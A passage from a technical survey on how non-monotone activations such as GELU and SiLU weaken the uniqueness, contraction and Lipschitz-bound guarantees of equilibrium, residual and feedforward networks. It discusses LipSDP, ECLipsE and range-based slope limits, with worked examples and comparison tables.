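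Some weights remain unrestricted. Revay and colleagues consider a W with rows (0, W₁₂) and (0, W₂₂), for which their condition requires only W₂₂ < 1. With GELU, W₁₂ can still take any value, but W₂₂ must lie in the one-neuron range. Similarly, a feedforward network written as an equilibrium network has a strictly triangular W, so it has exactly one solution whatever its activation.

The loop shift of the previous section repairs the whole construction. Put ψ(x) = φ(x) − αx as before. Then ψ/(β − α) has slopes in [0, 1], and the GELU network is equivalent to an equilibrium network with this activation and weights

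W̄ = (β − α)(I − αW)⁻¹W.

Revay and colleagues' condition on W̄ is equivalent to the general condition on W. A designer can therefore train W̄ with either paper's parametrisation and recover the original weights as W = W̄((β − α)I + αW̄)⁻¹. The inverse exists whenever W̄ meets the condition.

The algorithms that compute the output can be reused in the same way. Winston and Kolter use operator splitting, which alternates between a linear step and the proximal operator. One of their methods, Peaceman–Rachford splitting, converges for any positive step size. With step size 1, the proximal operator is the activation itself, so for the shifted network the algorithm only has to evaluate ψ/(β − α).

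*Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) keeps the original assumption that the activation comes from a convex function.

### Equilibrium networks with memory

*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) adds a state that evolves over time to an equilibrium network. At each step, a linear system supplies the network's pre-activations, and the network's output helps determine the next state. The paper assumes that the activation function φ is "piecewise differentiable and slope-restricted in [0, 1]" and says this holds for most activation functions in the literature. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) uses the same model class and the same kind of implicit equation.

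The guarantee is contraction, which means that any two trajectories with the same input approach each other exponentially, whatever their starting states. Contraction holds if the weights, a positive definite matrix P and a positive diagonal matrix Λ together satisfy a matrix inequality.

The one-state loop above is a recurrent equilibrium network with φ = GELU. Its weights satisfy this inequality with P = Λ = 1, because the matrix with rows (0.19, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1) is positive definite. The theorem therefore guarantees that the loop contracts if φ is ReLU. With GELU, the loop does not contract, because it has two stable equilibria for some d.

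Revay and colleagues avoid constrained optimisation by building the weights from a free matrix X. They form XᵀX + εI, with a small ε > 0, and read the weights off its blocks, so every X gives weights that satisfy the inequality. If a user changes only the activation, to GELU or SiLU, training still runs without error, but the resulting model has no valid guarantee.

The paper also describes acyclic networks, in which no neuron feeds back to itself within a time step. These networks always have a unique output at each step, even with GELU, but they do not necessarily contract over time. The one-state loop, for example, is acyclic but fails to contract.

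### Proximal and averaged activations

The proximal operator of a function f maps x to the z that minimises

½(x − z)² + f(z).

The proximal operator of a function f moves x towards smaller values of f, with a penalty for moving far. If f(z) is zero for z ≥ 0 and infinite otherwise, its proximal operator is ReLU. Combettes and Pesquet (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities*, show that many activations are proximal operators. They prove that the functions that are "increasing, 1-Lipschitzian, and take value 0 at 0" are exactly the proximal operators of convex functions with a minimum at 0. Here "increasing" allows flat stretches, since ReLU is one of their examples.

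One direction follows from the convexity of f. At the minimum, x − z is a slope of f at z, and the slopes of a convex function never decrease, so any two inputs satisfy Δz(Δx − Δz) ≥ 0. This is the ReLU constraint from the first section.

GELU and SiLU fail both requirements because their slopes fall below 0 for some inputs and exceed 1 for others. A proximal operator can have a slope above 1 if f is non-convex, but it can never decrease, because comparing the minimisers for two inputs gives ΔxΔz ≥ 0 for any f. Therefore, neither GELU nor SiLU is the proximal operator of any function.

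Combettes and Pesquet use the proximal form to study networks that repeat a group of layers many times. Under suitable conditions on the weights, the output converges to the solution of a variational inequality, a problem that generalises convex minimisation. This result does not apply directly to GELU.

Averaged operators are a wider class, and they need not be monotone. An activation R is averaged with constant κ if

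R(x) = (1 − κ)x + κQ(x)

for some non-expansive Q, where κ lies between 0 and 1. For a scalar function, this holds exactly when the slopes of R lie in [1 − 2κ, 1]. Proximal activations have κ = ½, and a larger κ allows some decrease. No κ allows a slope above 1, so unscaled GELU and SiLU are not averaged either.

*Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019) avoids this obstacle for Swish by multiplying the function by 10/11. Its slopes then range from about −0.091 to 0.99985. The paper reports κ ≈ 0.546, slightly above the 0.5454 that the slope limits give, and rounding up is safe. Dividing GELU by its largest slope gives κ ≈ 0.557.

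The constant κ determines how much the Lipschitz bound gains from knowing the weights of neighbouring layers. For one hidden layer the bound is

(1 − κ)‖W₂W₁‖ + κ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

The centre shift gives the same bound for slopes in [1 − 2κ, 1]. At κ = 1, the value for sin x and |x|, the bound reduces to the product of the norms. The paper concludes that proximal activations are preferable for stability.

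Their numerical example used 1,000 random networks with three weight matrices and ReLU activations. On average, the bound was 0.670 times the product of the matrix norms, and the norm of the multiplied matrices was 0.375 times that product. Because the bound is a weighted sum of matrix norms, these averages also determine its average for any other κ. For rescaled GELU, the average bound is about 0.706 times the product of the matrix norms. For ordinary GELU, each of the two hidden layers contributes another factor of 1.1289, which raises the average to about 0.90.

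The negative slope does not loosen the Lipschitz bound if every weight is non-negative. Combettes and Pesquet prove that the norm of the product of the weight matrices is then a Lipschitz constant of the network, for any averaged activation that acts on each neuron separately and is zero at zero. Rescaled GELU meets these conditions. With ordinary GELU, the bound only grows by a factor of 1.1289 for each activation layer.

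### Residual layers that should not expand

A residual layer adds its input to the output of a nonlinear branch. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the convex potential layer, which can be written as

x − 2Wφ(Wᵀx + b), with ‖W‖ = 1.

The layer takes one gradient descent step on a function of x that is convex if φ is monotone. The layer's Jacobian is I − 2WDWᵀ, where D is the diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes. With slopes in [0, 1], the eigenvalues of WDWᵀ lie between 0 and 1, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1 and the layer is non-expansive. A stack of any number of these layers then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which makes the design attractive for certified robustness.

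*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) derives convex potential layers and several other designs from one semidefinite condition. It also uses the condition to define a larger family, SDP-based Lipschitz layers, which replace the single norm with a diagonal scaling matrix and rely on the same eigenvalue argument.

When slopes lie in [α, β] with α ≤ 0, the eigenvalues of WDWᵀ lie in [α, β] and those of the Jacobian lie in [1 − 2β, 1 − 2α]. For GELU, α + β = 1, so the Jacobian's interval is symmetric and approximately equal to [−1.258, 1.258]. The layer can therefore stretch differences by a factor of up to 1.258, which gives a bound of 1.258¹² ≈ 15.7 over 12 layers. For SiLU, the bounds are 1.200 per layer and about 8.9 over 12 layers.

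These bounds can be attained. Suppose each of the 12 layers has one neuron with weight 1, and each bias is chosen so that one input gives a pre-activation of −√2 in every layer. Each layer then has slope 1.2578 at that input, so the network's Lipschitz constant is about 15.7.

A smaller step does not restore the guarantee, because the step moves points apart where GELU's slope is negative. If h replaces the factor 2, the largest possible stretch is at least 1 + 0.129h, which exceeds 1 for every h > 0.

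The same thing happens in continuous time. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) builds layers from differential equations and notes that a convex antiderivative of the activation, which GELU lacks, is enough to make a block 1-Lipschitz. With GELU and ‖W‖ = 1, the distance between two solutions of x′ = −Wφ(Wᵀx + b) can grow like e^(0.129t). The paper also combines expanding and contracting phases so that the whole block is non-expansive. A contracting phase could offset GELU's expansion if its rate times its duration is at least 0.129 times the duration of the GELU phase.

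### What rescaling can repair

Dividing GELU by 1.1289 makes it non-expansive but leaves it non-monotone, with slopes down to −0.1289/1.1289 ≈ −0.114. (In practice the divisor should be the safe limit, 1.129.) A residual layer with the rescaled activation can stretch differences by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.114 ≈ 1.228, so the bound over 12 layers is still about 11.8.

Shifting before dividing removes both defects. The activation (GELU(x) + 0.129x)/1.258 has slopes in [0, 1], so every guarantee in this section applies to it. In a convex potential layer it gives

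x − 1.590W·GELU(Wᵀx + b) − 0.205W(Wᵀx + b),

with coefficients rounded to three decimals. The last term is linear and makes up for the expansion that GELU causes.

| Activation | Slopes | Weights w with one solution for every b | κ | Residual layer | 12 residual layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | [0, 1] | below 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | [−0.129, 1.129] | −7.76 to 0.886 | none | 1.258 | 15.7 |
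| SiLU | [−0.100, 1.100] | −10.02 to 0.909 | none | 1.200 | 8.9 |
| GELU divided by its largest slope | [−0.114, 1] | −8.76 to 1 | 0.557 | 1.228 | 11.8 |
| SiLU divided by its largest slope | [−0.091, 1] | −11.02 to 1 | 0.545 | 1.182 | 7.4 |
| GELU shifted, then divided | [0, 1] | below 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Rescaling the activation is enough when the guarantee depends only on the size of the slopes. If φ is non-expansive, the Lipschitz constant of a plain layer Wφ(x) is at most the norm of W, whether or not φ is monotone, so the product of the weight norms bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network.

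Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, argue that the simple product of the layers' Lipschitz constants deserves more use as a bound. They describe GELU and Swish as "nearly monotonic" and question whether activations need to be monotone. Their own activation replaces each input x with the pair (cos x, sin x), which is far from monotone but never increases the distance between two inputs. They train the network so that the product bound stays below a target. In most of their classification tests, this method gave a lower loss than convex potential layers, SDP-based Lipschitz layers and two other designs.

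A small example in the same paper shows how monotonicity tightens a Lipschitz bound. The function is φ(μx) − φ(λx), with μ > λ > 0. Its Lipschitz constant is at most μ if the slopes of φ lie in [0, 1], but the bound rises to μ + λ if they lie in [−1, 1]. GELU's slope limits give 1.129μ + 0.129λ. With μ = 2 and λ = 1, the three bounds are 2, 3 and about 2.39. Calling GELU "nearly monotonic" is fair for a single layer like this one but misleading for a deep residual design, where the small excess multiplies from layer to layer.

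### Solvers that assume a lower limit of zero

The assumption also appears in software for certifying trained networks. The original ECLipsE, a fast layer-by-layer substitute for LipSDP, works only when αβ = 0. Xu and Sivaranjani list SiLU among the activations this condition excludes, and they developed ECLipsE-Gen partly to remove the restriction. Two of its variants solve a small semidefinite programme for each layer. A third, CF ("closed form"), needs no solver and runs almost instantly, but it requires αβ ≥ 0.

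To see why, suppose that all neurons share the same slope limits. At layer i, the algorithm has a positive definite matrix Mᵢ₋₁ that summarises the earlier layers, starting from M₀ = I. It chooses a multiplier λ and computes

X = Mᵢ₋₁ + αβλWᵢᵀWᵢ

Mᵢ = λI − ¼(α + β)²λ²WᵢX⁻¹Wᵢᵀ.

At the last layer N, the Lipschitz bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_N·M_{N−1}⁻¹·W_Nᵀ.

If the slope limits α and β satisfy αβ = 0, then X = Mᵢ₋₁ and a short formula gives λ. If both limits are positive, the closed-form variant widens the slope interval to [0, β], and if both are negative, to [α, 0]. Widening the interval is safe, but the method has no such adjustment for limits with opposite signs, because moving either one to zero would narrow the interval. The algorithm therefore checks the signs first and rejects GELU's global limits, which have opposite signs.

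Removing the check and ignoring the αβ term would be unsound. For one GELU neuron with both weights equal to 1, the formula would give λ = 2 and M₁ = 1, so the Lipschitz bound would be 1, which is below the true constant of 1.1289.

Xu and Sivaranjani call the sign condition very mild and say it holds for almost all commonly used activations. They also rely on it to prove that each layer's optimisation problem has a solution in all three variants. Their experiments use ReLU, leaky ReLU and ELU.

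For GELU, the theorem's conclusion still holds for the two variants that use a solver. As λ approaches zero, X approaches Mᵢ₋₁, which is positive definite, and Mᵢ is λI minus a term of order λ². A small enough positive λ therefore satisfies the constraints. The proof that the final bound is valid does not depend on the signs either. With GELU, however, the software loses a safeguard, the closed-form variant it falls back on when numerical errors make a solver's answer unusable.

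A closed form for opposite signs does exist. Let g be the largest eigenvalue of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ. If all neurons share the same limits and |α| < β, then

λ = 2/(β(β − α)g)

makes the smallest eigenvalue of Mᵢ as large as possible. At α = 0 this is the paper's own formula. For GELU it gives λ ≈ 1.408/g, and the αβ term must stay in X. The smallest eigenvalue of Mᵢ is then 1/(β²g), so the final bound is never worse than the product of the weight norms and one factor of β per activation layer. For a single neuron it gives 1.1289, the exact constant.

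Widening an interval whose limits have the same sign can make the bound much looser. In one experiment, Xu and Sivaranjani bounded a five-layer leaky ReLU network on a ball of radius 1/3125. Leaky ReLU has slope 1 or 0.01, and on such a small region most neurons keep a single slope. The variants that use a solver take these fixed slopes into account and certify a bound of 0.235, which matches the gradient norm at the centre. The closed-form variant replaces an interval such as [1, 1] with [0, 1] and certifies a bound of 10.3. With 30 layers, the corresponding bounds are about 0.0015 and 600,000.

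ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the version used in that experiment, computes slope limits for each neuron from the range of its inputs, so it accepts some GELU neurons. The closed-form variant accepts any neuron whose pre-activation stays on one side of the point where GELU reaches its minimum.

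## How much looser the Lipschitz bounds become

Replacing ReLU with GELU raises the Lipschitz bound that an analyst can certify for a feedforward network, because GELU's maximum slope is above 1 and its minimum slope is below 0. For both activations, the largest source of looseness is usually that the slope constraint allows every neuron to have its worst-case slope at the same time, regardless of the neurons' actual inputs.

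### Two neurons that partly cancel

The two-neuron function of Kuang and colleagues, φ(μx) − φ(λx) with μ > λ > 0, is small enough to show these effects separately. The slope interval gives the bound βμ − αλ, with the first neuron at slope β and the second at α. The Lipschitz constant β alone gives β(μ + λ).

With μ = 2 and λ = 1, direct calculation gives the following values.

| | ReLU | SiLU | GELU |
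|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the weight norms and β | 3.16 | 3.48 | 3.57 |
| Lipschitz constant only, β(μ + λ) | 3.00 | 3.30 | 3.39 |
| Norms after the centre shift | 2.08 | 2.40 | 2.49 |
| Slope interval, βμ − αλ | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.39 |
| True constant with the worst biases | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.39 |
| True constant without biases | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.31 |

Going from ReLU to GELU raises the slope-interval bound by 0.387, of which 0.258 comes from the larger β and 0.129 from the negative α. Both increases are small compared with the gap between the bound and the function's actual maximum slope. Without biases, the GELU version has a maximum slope of about 1.31, near x = 0.57, so the bound is 1.82 times the actual maximum, compared with 2 times for ReLU.

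Knowing the lower slope limit reduces the bound from β(μ + λ) to βμ − αλ, a difference of (α + β)λ. Since α + β = 1 for all three activations, the reduction is always λ. GELU therefore gets the same reduction despite its negative slope, but starts from a larger bound.

LipSDP reaches the slope-interval figure exactly. For a network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer, let pᵢ be the product of neuron i's input and output weights. LipSDP then certifies

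½|Σpᵢ| + rΣ|pᵢ|,

where r is half the width of the slope interval, about 0.629 for GELU. (The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality supplies the multipliers.) Here the products are 2 and −1, so the bound is 0.5 + 3 × 0.629 ≈ 2.39.

### Biases that attain the bound

A bias moves a neuron along its activation curve without changing any weight. Take

GELU(2x + √2) − GELU(x − √2).

At x = 0 the first neuron has pre-activation √2, where GELU is steepest, and the second has −√2, where GELU falls fastest. The slope is 2 × 1.1289 + 0.1289 ≈ 2.39, which equals the bound. For SiLU, biases of ±2.399 also make the slope equal its bound. For ReLU, the slope is 2 for any biases that turn the first neuron on and leave the second off.

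So the slope constraint is exact for this pair of neurons if the biases are unknown. No method that uses only the weights and the slope limits could certify a bound below 2.39, because for some choice of biases the Lipschitz constant would exceed that bound. The whole gap between 2.39 and 1.31 comes from not using the biases.

### What each extra layer adds

For a general network, replacing ReLU with GELU while keeping the same weights multiplies LipSDP's bound by a factor between β and β − α for each hidden layer. For GELU, this factor is between 1.129 and 1.258.

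The lower figure follows from a theorem of Xu and Sivaranjani, who prove that narrowing a slope interval never increases the bound. Since [0, β] lies inside [α, β], the bound for [α, β] is at least as large as the bound for [0, β]. An activation with slopes in [0, β] is β times one with slopes in [0, 1], so the bound for [0, β] is ReLU's bound multiplied by β for each hidden layer.

For the upper figure, write any slope s in [α, β] as

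s = βe − |α|(1 − e), with e between 0 and 1.

ReLU's constraint allows both e and 1 − e as slopes and stays the same when they are swapped, so ReLU's multipliers are valid for both terms. The triangle inequality then bounds the layer by (β + |α|) times its ReLU value, and the same argument applies to each layer in turn.

| Hidden layers | GELU, lowest factor | GELU, highest factor | SiLU, lowest factor | SiLU, highest factor |
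|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.58 | 1.21 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 2.07 | 3.96 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 15.7 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

The norm-product bound always grows by the smallest factor because it depends on the activation only through β. Replacing ReLU in twelve layers multiplies it by about 4.3 for GELU and 3.1 for SiLU. LipSDP's bound grows by at least the same factor, so its relative advantage over the norm product can shrink but not grow when GELU replaces ReLU.

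A chain of single neurons with weight 1 attains the lowest factor in the range, and layers built from the pair φ(x + √2) − φ(x − √2) attain the highest. The pair's slope at zero is β − α. Its output there is √2, so subtracting √2 returns the next layer's input to zero, where the slope is again β − α. With ReLU, the pair never increases the difference between two inputs, but twelve GELU pairs in sequence increase small differences near zero by a factor of 15.7, the same as the twelve residual layers described earlier.

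The larger bound is tight in these two constructions, where the GELU network is more sensitive than the ReLU network with the same weights and biases. Even without biases, the chain of twelve single GELU neurons reaches a slope of about 3.5 at an input near 2, compared with a bound of 4.3.

### Why wide networks stay far below the bound

A wide network's Lipschitz constant comes close to the norm product only if two coincidences occur at every layer. All the neurons that matter must be near their steepest slope for the same input, and the direction one weight matrix stretches most must line up with the direction the next one stretches most.

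Kuang and colleagues show that the norm product is exact for a generic square weight matrix followed by biases and an activation, but can become loose once a second weight matrix follows the activation. It is exact in the first case because some input puts every pre-activation at the activation's steepest point, which is √2 for GELU. In the second case, if all the slopes equal β, the Jacobian is βW₁W₀, whose norm can be much smaller than β‖W₁‖‖W₀‖.

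Typical slopes are also much smaller than the largest one. If the pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, the mean slope is ½ for ReLU, SiLU and GELU. The root-mean-square slope, which determines how a wide random layer changes the length of a typical difference between inputs, is 0.707 for ReLU and about 0.675 for GELU. If the pre-activations kept the same distribution through twelve layers, a typical difference would end up about 0.57 times as large with GELU as with ReLU, although the certified bound would be at least 4.3 times as large.

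*Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that multiplying a fixed vector in turn by the random weight matrices and the ReLU slopes changes its length by a factor between ½ and e, with high probability, if the width is large compared with the square of the depth. With Gaussian weights at the matching scale, each wide square layer has a spectral norm of about 2.83, so the product of the norms over twelve layers is about 262,000. Comparing the two somewhat overstates how loose the norm product is, because a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst input and direction, not a fixed one.

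Dead neurons, which ignore their input, are another reason why the true constant can be small. Kuang and colleagues give the example

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The norm product is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always zero and the true constant is 0.

With GELU, this neuron becomes active. GELU's output is negative for negative x, and the second layer multiplies it by −1000 and passes on the positive result. The network's steepest slope is then about 560,000, and the norm-product bound is 1.27 million. This bound is larger than the one for ReLU but much closer to the steepest slope of the network it describes.

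### A measurement on a trained network

Kuang and colleagues compared Lipschitz bounds on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits to at least 97 per cent test accuracy. The product of the three weight norms gave a bound of 26.78. *ECLipsE* certified a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds.

A faster method gave a bound in between, 21.94, in 31 seconds. It multiplies the rows and columns of neighbouring weight matrices by positive numbers that cancel, and searches for the numbers that minimise the norm product. With ReLU, this rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. GELU lacks this property, but the bound still holds because the activation slopes appear in the Jacobian as a diagonal matrix D. A diagonal scaling Λ satisfies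 Λ⁻¹DΛ = D, so replacing D with Λ⁻¹DΛ leaves the Jacobian unchanged.

The rescaled bound equals the LipSDP bound for the slope interval [−β, β], because when the slope limits are equal in size and opposite in sign, the off-diagonal blocks of the LMI vanish and the multipliers become the scaling factors. The drop from 21.94 to 17.88 is therefore how much the bound for this network tightens when the lower slope limit rises from −1 to ReLU's 0.

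The paper concludes that rescaling accounts for more than half of the semidefinite method's tightness. Its share is 54 per cent when the improvement is measured in absolute terms. Measured as factors, the two steps contribute almost equally, since rescaling multiplies the bound by 0.82 and the lower slope limit multiplies it by 0.82 again. The comparison covers only one network. Kuang and colleagues add that the semidefinite and rescaled bounds are almost the same in other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser.

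Only the ReLU column in this table is measured. The other values are rough estimates of what the same weights would give with GELU or SiLU, calculated from the ReLU measurements and the slope limits.

| Bound | ReLU, measured | SiLU, calculated | GELU, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 26.78 | 32.4 | 34.1 |
| Rescaled norm product | 21.94 | 26.5 | 28.0 |
| Semidefinite bound | 17.88 | 21.6 to 26.5 | 22.8 to 28.0 |

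The semidefinite bound can't exceed the rescaled one, because GELU's interval lies inside [−1.129, 1.129]. The lower end of each range assumes that 17.88 is the best value LipSDP could certify for ReLU, though *ECLipsE* may not quite reach that best value. At best, a semidefinite bound with GELU would be slightly larger than the rescaled norm product with ReLU.

### Bounds that ignore the biases

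All of these bounds use the weights and the slope limits but not the biases. Kuang and colleagues prove that this can make them arbitrarily loose. Their example for sine is

sin(x + π) + sin(x + 2π) + … + sin(x + 2dπ),

a hidden layer of 2d neurons in which each term cancels its neighbour. The function is zero everywhere. With all the biases set to zero instead, it is 2d·sin x, whose Lipschitz constant is 2d. A method that ignores biases must give both networks the same bound, so it has to return at least 2d for a function that never changes. Semidefinite methods do no better here than the norm product, because the slopes of sine fill the whole interval [−1, 1].

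Their ReLU example has d neurons with input weights of 1 and output weights that alternate between −1 and 1. If the biases are all equal, the neurons cancel and the true constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the constant is d/2. In both cases, the norm product is d and LipSDP certifies d/2, which is exact for the alternating biases.

The paper describes the looseness as infinite for sine but only proportional to the width for ReLU and tanh. Its ReLU construction doesn't support that distinction, because the true Lipschitz constant can be zero there too, which makes the ratio of the bound to the true constant infinite.

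With GELU in the same construction, the norm product is 1.129d and the LipSDP bound is 0.629d. The network attains the LipSDP bound when the biases are ±√2, and equal biases again reduce the function to zero. GELU's LipSDP bound is 26 per cent higher than ReLU's, the largest increase possible for one hidden layer. This hardly matters for the network with equal biases, because ReLU's bound was already infinitely loose.

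### The argument for giving up monotone activations

These examples show why Kuang and colleagues chose the pair (cos x, sin x) as their activation. Shifting x only changes the weights applied to the cosine and sine, by the addition formulas, so the layers no longer need biases, which the bound would not reflect. The pair also has no flat regions where a neuron could die, because its derivative always has length 1.

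The experiments used MNIST classifiers with ten Lipschitz limits from 10 to 100. The cosine–sine network had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten limits. At a limit of 100, the loss was 2.5 times as high for the sandwich layer, a design that satisfies LipSDP's condition by construction. Convex potential layers had a lower loss than the cosine–sine network at the three tightest limits, from 10 to 16.7. The differences in loss hardly affected test accuracy, which was between 98.05 and 98.79 per cent for every method and limit.

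As a control for the training method, ReLU networks were trained in the same way, with a penalty on the norm product. They also beat the sandwich layer at a limit of 100. The cosine–sine network's loss was 1.8 times lower than the ReLU control's at that limit, and 6 times lower at a limit of 10. So the training method explains part of the cosine–sine network's success at loose limits, and the activation matters most when the limit is tight.

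Their experiments with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, give more direct evidence about looseness. The certified constant was at most 1 in a norm learned during training, and a search over pairs of inputs gave a lower bound on the true constant. The certified constant was 1.3 to 1.9 times this lower bound for the cosine–sine networks, 1.9 to 4.0 times for the penalised ReLU networks and 2.6 to 9.1 times for the sandwich networks. The search may have missed steeper pairs, so the real looseness could be smaller. A constant of 1 in the learned norm can also correspond to a much larger constant in the Euclidean norm.

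This is good evidence that the norm product can be tight enough to train with, but much weaker evidence in favour of GELU. The cosine–sine pair works because it preserves the length of every small change and absorbs the biases. GELU is also non-monotone, but it has neither of these properties, which make non-monotonicity worthwhile in the cosine–sine pair.

### What semidefinite bounds still offer

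An analyst given a finished network can't retrain it to have a small norm product, and the product can be too large to be useful. Kuang and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which it was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. They also prove that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make the product arbitrarily large without changing the network's function. This rescaling doesn't change the LipSDP bound when each neuron has a separate multiplier, because the multipliers absorb it.

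*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls LipSDP's bounds the least conservative with a polynomial-time guarantee, but says the method scales badly to deep and wide networks. In the LipSDP paper, Fazlyab and colleagues report bounds for MNIST networks that almost equal the true Lipschitz constant. Some of that agreement should be discounted because they attribute it to the version with the most multipliers, which couples neurons in the way that was later found to be unsound.

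The centre shift is a compromise between computation and tightness. Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipLT on ReLU networks trained on MNIST, bounding the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores and averaging over all pairs of classes. The average bound was 266 with the norm product and 64 with LipLT. In the two-neuron example, LipLT's bound for GELU is 2.49, only 4 per cent above the exact slope-interval value.

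No published study appears to compare LipSDP-type bounds for GELU or SiLU networks with those for ReLU networks. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) derives SiLU's constant and states LipSDP for general slope limits, but does not combine them to compare bounds across networks. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) describes slopes in [0, 1] as LipSDP's main restriction and extends the method to activations that sort or reflect groups of neurons, such as GroupSort and Householder. Xu and Sivaranjani's benchmark on small networks covers 13 algorithms and 20 combinations of depth and width, but every network uses ReLU because one of the competing algorithms works only with ReLU.

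A direct experiment would also have to separate the effect of the activation from that of training. Networks trained with GELU end up with different weights from those trained with ReLU, and a modest difference in the weight norms could outweigh a factor of 1.13 to 1.26 per layer.

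## Tighter constraints from input ranges and from the shape of the curve

The Lipschitz bounds above let each neuron take any slope that its activation has anywhere on the real line. But a network's biases and permitted inputs keep each pre-activation within a range. The slope limits over that range are often narrower, and using them never loosens LipSDP's bound. An analyst bounding the outputs themselves, rather than differences between outputs, can also use properties of the GELU and SiLU curves that a slope interval leaves out.

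### Slope limits on a known range

Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation stays in [l, u]. GELU's slope rises between −√2 and √2 and falls on either side, which gives a simple rule:

- α is −0.129 if the range contains −√2, and otherwise the smaller of GELU′(l) and GELU′(u).
- β is 1.129 if the range contains √2, and otherwise the larger of GELU′(l) and GELU′(u).

For SiLU, the turning points are ±2.3994 and the extreme values are −0.1 and 1.1. The table gives four examples, with α rounded down and β rounded up.

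| Range | GELU's slopes | SiLU's slopes |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | [0.132, 0.868] | [0.260, 0.740] |
| [−0.7, 3] | [0.023, 1.129] | [0.176, 1.100] |
| [−4, −3] | [−0.012, −0.0005] | [−0.089, −0.052] |
| [3, 4] | [1.0005, 1.012] | [1.052, 1.089] |

On [−0.5, 0.5], GELU and SiLU are both monotone and non-expansive, so none of the difficulties in the earlier sections arise. GELU is monotone on any range above −0.752, so results that need only α ≥ 0 apply there without a shift. Results that need slopes in [0, 1] also require β ≤ 1, which holds if the range also stays below 0.751, because φ′(x) + φ′(−x) = 1.

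On [−4, −3], GELU is almost constant, and its slopes are all negative and lie in an interval only 0.012 wide. The product αβ is therefore positive, so the αβ term makes the LMI easier to satisfy, whereas it makes the LMI harder to satisfy under GELU's global slope limits.

GELU's second derivative is at most 0.8 in absolute value, so the width of its slope interval, β − α, is at most 0.8(u − l). For SiLU the factor is 0.5. Shortening the range therefore always helps with GELU, but never reduces its slope to a single value. ReLU's slope interval, by contrast, is [0, 1] on any range that crosses zero, however short, and a single number on any range that doesn't.

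For the two-neuron function GELU(2x) − GELU(x), the global LipSDP bound is 2.39. Restricting the input to |x| ≤ 0.25 keeps the first neuron's slope at or below 0.868 and the second's at or above 0.304, which lowers the bound to 1.43. The function's steepest slope on this range is 1.04.

### Computing the ranges layer by layer

The permitted inputs directly determine the ranges for the first layer. For later layers, the ranges must be carried through the activations and weights, which three papers do in different ways.

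In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) unroll a recurrent network over N time steps into a feedforward network with one layer per step. They use interval arithmetic at each step, finding the smallest and largest weighted sums that the current intervals allow and applying tanh to both ends to get the next intervals.

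Hashemi and colleagues enclose each activation between two straight lines on its range and pass those lines through the next weight matrix. Unlike plain intervals, the lines keep some of the relation between a neuron's input and its output.

Xu and Sivaranjani get the ranges from Lipschitz bounds. Their algorithm, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, takes a ball of permitted inputs and goes through the network once, layer by layer. At layer i, the matrix Mᵢ₋₁ summarises the earlier layers, and the diagonal entries of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ are the squares of Lipschitz bounds from the network's input to each pre-activation. Each bound, multiplied by the ball's radius, limits how far the pre-activation can move from its value at the centre. The algorithm turns the resulting range into slope limits, chooses the layer's multipliers, computes Mᵢ and moves on. In the first layer, where M₀ = I, the bound is the norm of the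 neuron's weight row, and the range is exact.

Neither interval nor Lipschitz bounds always give the shorter range. We can compare them on a network with two GELU layers of one neuron each, weights of 1, no biases and |x| ≤ 0.5.

| Source of the second neuron's range | Range | Largest slope there | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global limits) | all real numbers | 1.129 | 1.274 |
| Lipschitz bound times radius | [−0.434, 0.434] | 0.825 | 0.716 |
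| Interval arithmetic | [−0.154, 0.346] | 0.765 | 0.664 |

Interval arithmetic gives the tighter bound here, equal to the true constant, but it treats inputs as independent. If a neuron adds 100 inputs with weight 0.1 each, and the input vector stays in a ball of radius ε around zero, interval arithmetic gives the range ±10ε, while the Lipschitz method gives the exact range ±ε. Both ranges are valid, so an analyst can compute both and keep the overlap.

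Code that bounds tanh's output by applying it to both ends of the input interval must be corrected for GELU, because this method works only for monotone functions. For the range [−2, 1] it gives outputs between −0.046 and 0.841, although GELU falls to −0.170 at −0.752, inside that range. The correct lower bound is −0.170 whenever the range contains −0.752, and otherwise the smaller of the two end values. The upper bound is always the larger end value. Hamelbeck and Schiffer also start the hidden state in [−1, 1] because tanh's outputs always lie in that interval. GELU has no upper limit, so the analyst must supply a starting range. In a transformer, layer normalisation can provide one.

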